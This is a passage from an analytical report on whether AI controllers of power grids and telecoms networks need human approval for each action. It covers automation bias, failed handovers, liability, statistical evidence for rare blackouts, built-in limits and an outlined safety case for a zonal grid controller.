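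A second reason is that pre-approved limits cover only the conditions somebody thought of. Suppose a flood is about to reach a substation that the network model shows as healthy. An operator who has heard about the flood can refuse to route more power through the substation, while a controller without that information will continue as normal. Regular involvement may also keep operators ready for such situations. A working group of CIGRE, the international association for large power systems, warns that less human oversight can leave people with a poorer understanding of how AI-driven results affect operations.

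A third reason for requiring human approval is public consent. Some grid decisions determine who bears a loss, such as which district loses power so that the others can keep theirs. People may accept such a decision from an accountable official but not from a machine, even if both would choose the same district. But automatic load shedding has cut off districts for decades, using lists that engineers drew up beforehand. Since an operator with six seconds to act could not consult anyone, the public can reasonably demand a say in the list instead.

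### How well people approve and supervise

Measurements of grid operators approving AI actions are hard to find. AI4REALNET, a European research project on grids, railways and air traffic, has developed 62 performance indicators and methods for assessing operators' workload and trust. Its summary for the year to September 2025, in CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, contains no results from operators. Most of the evidence therefore comes from laboratories and other kinds of control room.

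Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though correct instrument readings contradicted it. The exact figures may not carry over to trained dispatchers.

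On 14 August 2003 the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working without warning. The company's operators did not realise this for more than an hour, during which three major lines failed. Other companies telephoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators assumed that little was wrong because their alarms were silent. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people.

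Too many alarms can be as bad as none. Two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion in 1994, or one every 2.4 seconds. Approval requests on a power grid could pile up in the same way. One of RTE's operations centres may eventually supervise about 23 zones. If a storm required orders in ten of them at once, each within 15 seconds, a single approver would have 1.5 seconds to consider each one.

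*Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) treats a poor handover from automatic to human control as a major hazard of automation in nuclear plants. At Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, staff did not properly complete the switch from automatic to manual control of the control rods, and reactor power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds. The paper lists many ways a handover can fail. For example, the request to take over may come too late, or the person may take over before understanding the state of the plant. The paper is a hazard analysis and does not estimate how often these failures happen, but it suggests that a safety case should include evidence that the operator can take over.

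Whether human approval is still worthwhile depends partly on the harm done by refusing safe orders. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a checker passes 10,000 orders a year, of which ten are unsafe because the network records are wrong. An approver with independent information catches six of them but wrongly refuses 1% of the safe orders, or about 100. If the orders let curtailed solar plants produce more, the refusals waste a little energy and the approver is probably worth having. If the orders relieve overloaded lines, each refusal may let a line trip, and the approver could easily do more harm than good.

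### Approving limits, and who answers for harm

People can approve the system's limits instead of each action. Sharma and Pursiainen call one version of this "human-in-command", in which people also set the thresholds at which the system must refer a decision to them. They recommend it mainly for crises and unexpected events, and say one infrastructure may need to combine it with supervision and approval of each action.

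Approving limits instead of each action gives people time to exercise judgment. Engineers can spend weeks on the studies, neighbouring companies can object, and a regulator can publish the result. The public also has more say than it would if an operator approved each action. But reviewers can still approve limits without enough scrutiny, as Rogers did with its risk scores, and one careless approval then covers thousands of actions. Limits therefore need an expiry date and a list of changes that trigger an earlier review.

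Requiring a person to approve each action can weaken accountability, although critics worry that nobody will answer for an action that nobody approved. If an operator has two seconds to accept a recommendation and no way to check it, their approval mostly determines who gets blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", meaning a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over.

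No current rule says exactly how to divide responsibility when people approve limits. For the feeder, a reasonable division might look like this:

| What went wrong | Who should answer first | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| The checker released an order outside the limits | The feeder's operator, which may have a claim against the supplier | The order, the prediction and the software version |
| The limits were too wide | The company and the people who approved them | The studies behind the limits |
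| The feeder changed after approval | Whoever had the duty to review the limits | The review date and the agreed triggers |
| Another company supplied false data | Open to dispute, unless a contract settles it | The source and time of every input |

This works only if the records exist. CISA and its partners recommend logging AI decisions under a separate identity from those of human users and ordinary machines, so investigators can tell who or what gave an order.

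According to Mondaq, it remains an open question whether a company faces the same penalties when an AI decision breaks a NERC standard as when a human decision does. When NERC sets a penalty, it considers, among other things, whether the company had a compliance programme and reported the violation itself, so a company that had documented its limits would presumably be in a better position. If an AI system causes a power plant to fail, injured parties might sue the supplier over a defective product or the plant's owner for inadequate oversight and testing. If the AI controlled a safety-critical system, courts might even apply strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Ordinary insurance policies may exclude the loss.

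In Europe, a revised product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products sold after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury and damaged property without proving negligence. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as a day's lost trade, which make up much of the cost of a blackout.

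## Which transport arguments carry over to shared infrastructure

Each of the five arguments from the first section depends on a condition that transport engineers can usually meet. Power grids and communications networks meet some of these conditions for small, local hazards, but rarely for a failure of the whole network.

### Enforced limits

An interlocking can enforce its limits because its rule covers the whole hazard of train collisions and its own sensors detect whether the track is clear. Faulty traffic-control software cannot alter the sensors' readings.

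A grid checker seldom has evidence this good. Meters can confirm that a line is within its rating now, but N-1 security concerns the flow after a failure that has not happened, so the checker has to calculate that flow from a network model and compare it with a line rating. When the true ratings were 20% below the modelled ones, the checker that Rafy tested accepted 30% of the unsafe actions. The argument therefore carries over only for quantities that someone can compare with independent measurements. Where several controllers use one line, somebody also has to divide the capacity among them before the argument holds.

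Telecoms networks have a few limits as clear as the interlocking's. A core router can count the routes it has accepted and refuse any beyond a set limit, whoever sends them, so the argument carries over fully for that hazard. Most decisions are harder to check. Sharma (2026), of the equipment maker Ericsson, writes in *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* that the industry has no standard way to intercept an AI system's individual decisions before they change a live network. He proposes grading each decision by factors such as its scope, its reversibility and the importance of the service. The network would carry out and log the least critical decisions and check those at the next level against fixed bounds. A second AI agent would review more critical decisions, and several agents would have to agree on the most critical. Only the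 check against fixed bounds resembles an interlocking, so it should probably apply to the most critical decisions as well.

### A safe fallback

Stopping a train is a good fallback as long as it harms nobody else. The robotaxis that stalled together in San Francisco and Wuhan did harm others. Stopping a whole grid always harms others, because generation has to match demand at every moment and stopping it causes a blackout.

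A single controller can still stop while the grid keeps running, for instance by handing over to older control logic. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, set out three claims that such a design needs:

1. A monitor notices when the system leaves its defined bounds, and hands over before the system becomes unsafe.
2. The older logic can keep the system safe from that point on.
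3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the older logic fail.

They say the design's viability depends on how fast the system can change state. Lightning can overload a line instantly, so on a grid the first claim holds only if operators had already made the grid secure against that fault. The second claim may not hold either if a better controller lets a company send 500 MW more over the same lines, because the older logic would then take over a more heavily loaded grid than the one engineers tested it on.

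Cloud companies are better placed than grid operators because they can often freeze the network's settings or restore the previous version while customers' programs keep running. That fails if a change has deleted data or, as at Rogers, cut engineers off from the equipment. The transport argument applies in part to both kinds of network, but a grid operator has to prepare the fallback before a fault occurs.

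### Comparison with an accepted system

The driverless-train project could defend a target of one missed obstacle in a hundred because human drivers miss about as many. This argument requires a system that people already accept, that does the same job, and that has a measured failure rate.

Habli and colleagues give two examples from outside transport. A satellite system for detecting wildfires is allowed no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. A learned model for treating sepsis recommended a sudden large change in the dose of one drug in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. Retraining the model with a penalty for such changes cut the figure to 8%. Comparing the model with clinicians revealed the hazard and gave engineers a target, although 8% is still more than twice the clinicians' rate.

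On a grid, whether an autonomous controller counts as safe can depend on what it is compared with. RTE's zonal controller, for example, has 15 seconds after a fault to order a wind farm to produce less. It adds a risk if operators would otherwise have curtailed the wind farm in advance, because the fault would then have done no harm. But it is much safer than operators who would have waited for the fault and then telephoned the wind farm. A company that used to curtail in advance should not quote only the comparison with telephoning.

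Comparison can therefore support claims about a single function, such as relieving overloads, but not yet claims about blackouts, because no grid has had enough blackouts under stable conditions to give a reliable reference rate. A cloud company may have good records of its engineers' changes, but outsiders can use those records only if the company publishes them.

### Independent layers

Separate layers need separate data as well as separate software. Transport does not always meet this condition. The Taiwanese F-16 may be an example, because Auto GCAS would have taken its data from the computer that had reportedly failed. Xia's ordinary checker approved 95% of unsafe requests when it and the agent relied on the same false telemetry. AWS's three Enactors all took plans from one Planner.

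Using a second AI model as the checker makes this worse. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a weak safeguard because the second model often has the same data and blind spots as the first. Habli and colleagues suggest treating a dangerous capability of a general-purpose model as a common-cause failure, since it is a problem in any application. If a grid company used one such model to propose orders, review them and brief the operators, a single flaw could affect all three steps.

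Some connections between layers are hard to see. Bye (2026) warns in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that maintenance at a nuclear plant can introduce a fault that stays hidden while the plant runs. On a grid, an engineer might use the same outdated drawing to set a relay and to update the controller's network model. The argument transfers in part, to layers with data that engineers can trace to different sources. One example is a relay that measures the current on its own line.

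### The operating record and rare blackouts

Waymo's cars drive millions of broadly similar miles a week. A national grid gains one system-year of experience per year.

Suppose a company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its automated grid averages fewer than one system-wide blackout every 20 years. By the rule of three, it needs 3 × 20 = 60 system-years without a blackout. Ten grids could supply this evidence in six years, but only if they ran the same controller in similar conditions and failed independently. If one blackout occurred, the requirement would rise to about 95 system-years.

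A shorter record is very weak evidence. If the true rate were one blackout in ten years, twice the claimed limit, the grid would still have a 61% chance of five clean years. A grid that just met the claim would have a 78% chance. The measure of evidence from the first section then comes to

(0.78 − 0.61) / (0.78 + 0.61) ≈ 0.12,

which is close to nothing. And if the company releases a new version every year, no version gains more than one system-year. Winther and Fredriksen note that researchers had shown by 1993 that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for safety-critical software.

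Near misses are more common than blackouts, so engineers can measure their rate sooner. If a grid has 12 near misses a year, it can expect a blackout about every 42 years if one in 500 would turn into a blackout, or about every eight years if one in 100 would. Counting near misses does not show which fraction is right, so engineers have to analyse how each one could have spread. The count is more useful for detecting change. A year with 24 or more would suggest that the rate had risen, because at a constant rate of 12 a year, chance would produce that many in less than one year in 500.

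Many small zones also help, up to a point. If 68 zones run for five years without a serious failure, they provide 340 zone-years, and the failure rate per zone is below 3/340, or about one in 113 years. Across all 68 zones, that still allows up to 0.6 failures a year. If one in ten of those failures had a shared cause, such as a software update, and hit most zones at once, the grid could have such an event about every 17 years, which is more often than the company claims. Zone-years without failures do not show how large that shared fraction is.

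Simulation can supply thousands of faults, including ones too dangerous to stage. A controller that handles 10,000 simulated faults has a failure probability below 0.03%, but only for faults like those in the simulator. More runs cannot reveal a mechanism that the simulator omits, so engineers have to compare the simulator with reality. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) does this for air traffic control by reproducing 31 exercises from a controllers' training course and comparing the simulated flights with the recorded ones. According to the paper, using AI controllers in live operations would still need substantial further validation. Dai and colleagues say that simulators should generate rare events on purpose, because otherwise they mostly reinforce average behaviour.

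Cloud and telecoms networks fall in between. Small changes repeated on hundreds of servers build a useful record within days, but changes that could disconnect everyone are rarer and, as at Rogers, may all be different.

The table gives the verdict for each argument:

| Argument | What makes it work in transport | Power grids | Cloud and telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced limits | The rule covers the hazard, and independent sensors can check it | In part, for quantities that meters can confirm | Whole for simple limits on one device, otherwise in part |
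| Safe fallback | Stopping or recovering harms nobody else | In part, if operators prepare before the fault | In part, unless data or access is lost |
| Operating record | One design gains many similar, independent trials | Not at all for blackouts, in part for single zones | In part for repeated small changes, not at all for changes to the core |
| Comparison | An accepted system does the same job at a known failure rate | In part for single functions, not at all for blackouts | In part, if the company has records of people's changes |
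| Independent layers | The layers have separate sensors as well as separate software | In part, where each layer has its own measurements | In part, where data and access are also separate |

### Published attempts at transfer

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) Argument of Habli and colleagues is a template for safety cases in any field. Its top level is an ethical argument that everyone affected gets a fair share of the benefits and remaining risks. That argument rests on a second one, that the whole system is safe enough throughout its life, both inside and outside the conditions engineers designed it for. Arguments about each AI model support the second argument.

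The template's ethical part suits shared networks well. It claims that no group bears risk without benefit, so a company automating its grid would have to say what neighbouring networks gain from the controller. The template helps less with the state estimate. Habli and colleagues warn that a monitor often has no true value against which to judge a running AI component, but their example is an image classifier. None of their examples comes from a grid or telecoms network, and they call for more case studies of actual systems.

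Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues compare grids, railways and air traffic in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. Their framework comes from the AI4REALNET project, which includes operators from all three fields. They found that decisions in these fields have much in common, such as time pressure, uncertainty and a large number of possible actions. Railways and air traffic were the most alike, but the consequences of decisions were largely specific to each field. This suggests that methods for organising decisions transfer more easily than arguments about harm.

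The framework describes three ways of working: people decide with AI advice, people and AI decide jointly, or AI acts alone and people can take back detailed control after a fault. Its grid case study covers only the first. A transmission operator uses a tool called GridOptions, which offers staff several plans for avoiding overloads in the next 24 hours. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want the tool to be proven reliable before it is given a larger role, and say it still lacks measures of uncertainty and robustness. According to CORDIS, AI4REALNET plans tests in 12 scenarios, with software agents that simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures. The project runs until March 2027, according to AIODP, so it may yet produce evidence about AI that acts alone.

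Winther and Fredriksen prefer to base the safety claims on conventional equipment and make none about the AI. Their favoured design keeps an independent safety function that engineers have already assured. In each control cycle, a monitor decides whether the AI or the older controller acts, and the AI may keep learning. If the AI behaves badly, it triggers the safety function more often, which they class as a reliability problem, not a safety problem. Railway signals that turn to stop are one of their examples.

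Bye makes a similar proposal for nuclear plants. Engineers would restrict the AI to limited inputs and outputs, and the safety claim could then rest on the traditional systems. (He thinks full autonomy might be acceptable for a reactor on the moon, because it depends largely on the worst case.)

Reliability and safety are harder to separate on a grid than on a railway. A train stopped needlessly by signals makes its passengers late, but when protection disconnects a line needlessly, the flow moves to other lines, and the grid may be unable to withstand another fault until operators have adjusted it. Suppose the adjustment takes half an hour and other faults strike the area once a week. Each needless disconnection then has about a 0.3% chance of coinciding with another fault. With one needless disconnection a year, this happens about once in 340 years. With ten, it happens about once in 34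 years, even if the protection itself never fails. A grid company can use this approach, but its safety case must also limit how often the AI triggers the protection.

### Limits built into the controller

Dai and colleagues argue that invariants, conditions that must hold at every step, should be built into the controller rather than left to checks after it has chosen an action. In a grid, these include keeping supply equal to demand and every flow within its limit. A generative model learns to produce plausible outputs, and in their view correcting these afterwards makes the system hard to certify.

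Suppose a controller keeps charging a battery to relieve a line, and a checker approves each order. Eventually the battery is full, and the zone has no fast response left for the next fault. A rule built into the controller to keep some capacity free would prevent this, but a checker that tests one order at a time would not.

They propose models that follow an equation of the form

dX/dt = v(X, t),

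where X is the state, such as the flow on a line, and v is a learned rule for how it changes. Chance affects only the starting point, so engineers can replay exactly how the model reached a result. They can also shape v to respect a limit. If a line can carry 100 MW, for example, v must never be positive when X is 100.

The controller's settings θ should then perform well in the worst plausible conditions:

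min over θ of max over P of E_P[C(θ, x)].

Here x stands for conditions such as weather and outages, C is the resulting cost, and P ranges over the probability distributions the designers consider plausible. Suppose setting A costs 10 on an ordinary day and 1,000 in a storm, while setting B costs 15 on an ordinary day and 100 in a storm. If storms come on one day in 1,000, A is cheaper on average, at about 11 compared with 15. If they might come on one day in 100, A's average could reach 20 and B's only 16, so the rule selects B. Dai and colleagues see N-1 security as the same kind of reasoning, since operators plan for failures rather than typical days.

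The paper is conceptual and reports no test of such a controller on a grid. It also acknowledges that a predictable model is not necessarily safe, and can spread a mistake faster if its invariants are wrong. For power grids, it advises passing AI recommendations through security checks. The practical conclusion is to use both built-in limits and a separate checker. The limits reduce how often the checker has to intervene, and the checker can catch errors in how engineers built the limits.

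### A safety case for a zonal controller

The outline below is for a hypothetical controller like RTE's. It uses the earlier example, in which a fault overloads a line by 15 MW, protection disconnects the line after a minute, and curtailment takes 45 seconds to work. It draws on SACE, a method from McDermid and colleagues that starts with the operating context and its hazards.

The top claim might read:

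*In the approved conditions, the controller may curtail generation and charge batteries in this zone without approval of each order. It causes a line to trip less than once in 50 years, and the rest of the grid can withstand its failure, even if every controller with the same software fails at once.*

The limit on trips is expressed as a rate because a record can support it. The record would need to cover 150 zone-years without such a trip, which 68 similar zones could provide in a little over two years. The claim about the rest of the grid is a fixed requirement, like those in PRC-012-2, because no realistic record could support a rate for blackouts.

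| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it | Event that withdraws authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The controller can send only listed orders, up to 100 MW in total | Proof of the checker's logic; tests with forbidden orders | There is another route to the wind farms | A site receives an order that the checker did not release |
| 2. Orders change flows by at least 80% of the predicted amount | Measurements that the state estimate does not use | Switching outside the zone has altered the sensitivities | A measured response falls below 80% |
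| 3. Orders take effect in time | Tests of a real controller with broken and slow links | The storm that causes the fault also slows the link | A site takes more than five seconds to acknowledge a message |
| 4. The zone has enough generation to cut | Past forecasts compared with actual output | Small solar plants that nobody can turn down produce most of the power | Forecast controllable output falls below 37.5 MW |
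| 5. The controller rarely causes protection to act | Records of every trip and every order that the checker refused | Staff do not record near misses | Trips or refusals exceed the number assumed |
| 6. Operators can make the zone safe without the controller | Timed drills in several zones at once | One fault disables many zones together | Too few operators are on shift to take over |
| 7. The controllers together do not endanger the wider grid | A joint study with neighbouring operators; staged updates | A faulty version makes every zone curtail at once | Two zones show the same software fault |
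| 8. Claims 1 to 7 cover every serious hazard | A hazard analysis that outsiders have reviewed | Nobody thought of a particular hazard | An incident occurs that the analysis cannot explain |

The five-second limit in claim 3 comes from the controller's 15-second deadline for sending an order, which Mussi and colleagues call the "last time to decide". The controller may need five seconds to notice the overload and another five to learn that an order has not arrived, which leaves five for a second attempt.

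Claim 2 needs regular tests, because a controller that acts only a few times a year produces too little evidence. The controller could cut a wind farm's output by 10 MW for five minutes once a month. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the flow should fall by 5 MW, and the controller would lose its authority if the flow fell by less than 4 MW. Each test would lose less than 1 MWh of generation.

For claim 7, if 30 zones each curtailed 100 MW, they would use up continental Europe's fast reserve. That reserve must also cover losses elsewhere, so the company should run a new version in far fewer than 30 zones until it has evidence that the version works.

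Withdrawing the controller's authority is a fallback that can itself go wrong. If operators need ten minutes to curtail in advance, the trigger has to act while the zone is still safe. If each of the eight triggers acted falsely once a year in each of 68 zones, operators would face 544 false withdrawals a year, or about three every two days, and might start to ignore them. Dai and colleagues suggest a graded response, in which a first breach narrows the permitted actions, persistent breaches bring back a more conservative policy, and a continuing high risk requires human approval. That would suit a slow rise in refused orders, but the controller should lose its authority immediately if an order bypasses the checker. In either case, a person should restore authority only after finding the cause.

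Claim 6 is probably the hardest to support. A drill might show that one team can take over three zones in ten minutes, but a storm could disable the links to twenty. The company could employ more operators or install backup links. Otherwise, it would have to curtail in advance in some of those zones whenever forecasters expected such a storm, and lose part of the saving it bought the controllers to achieve.
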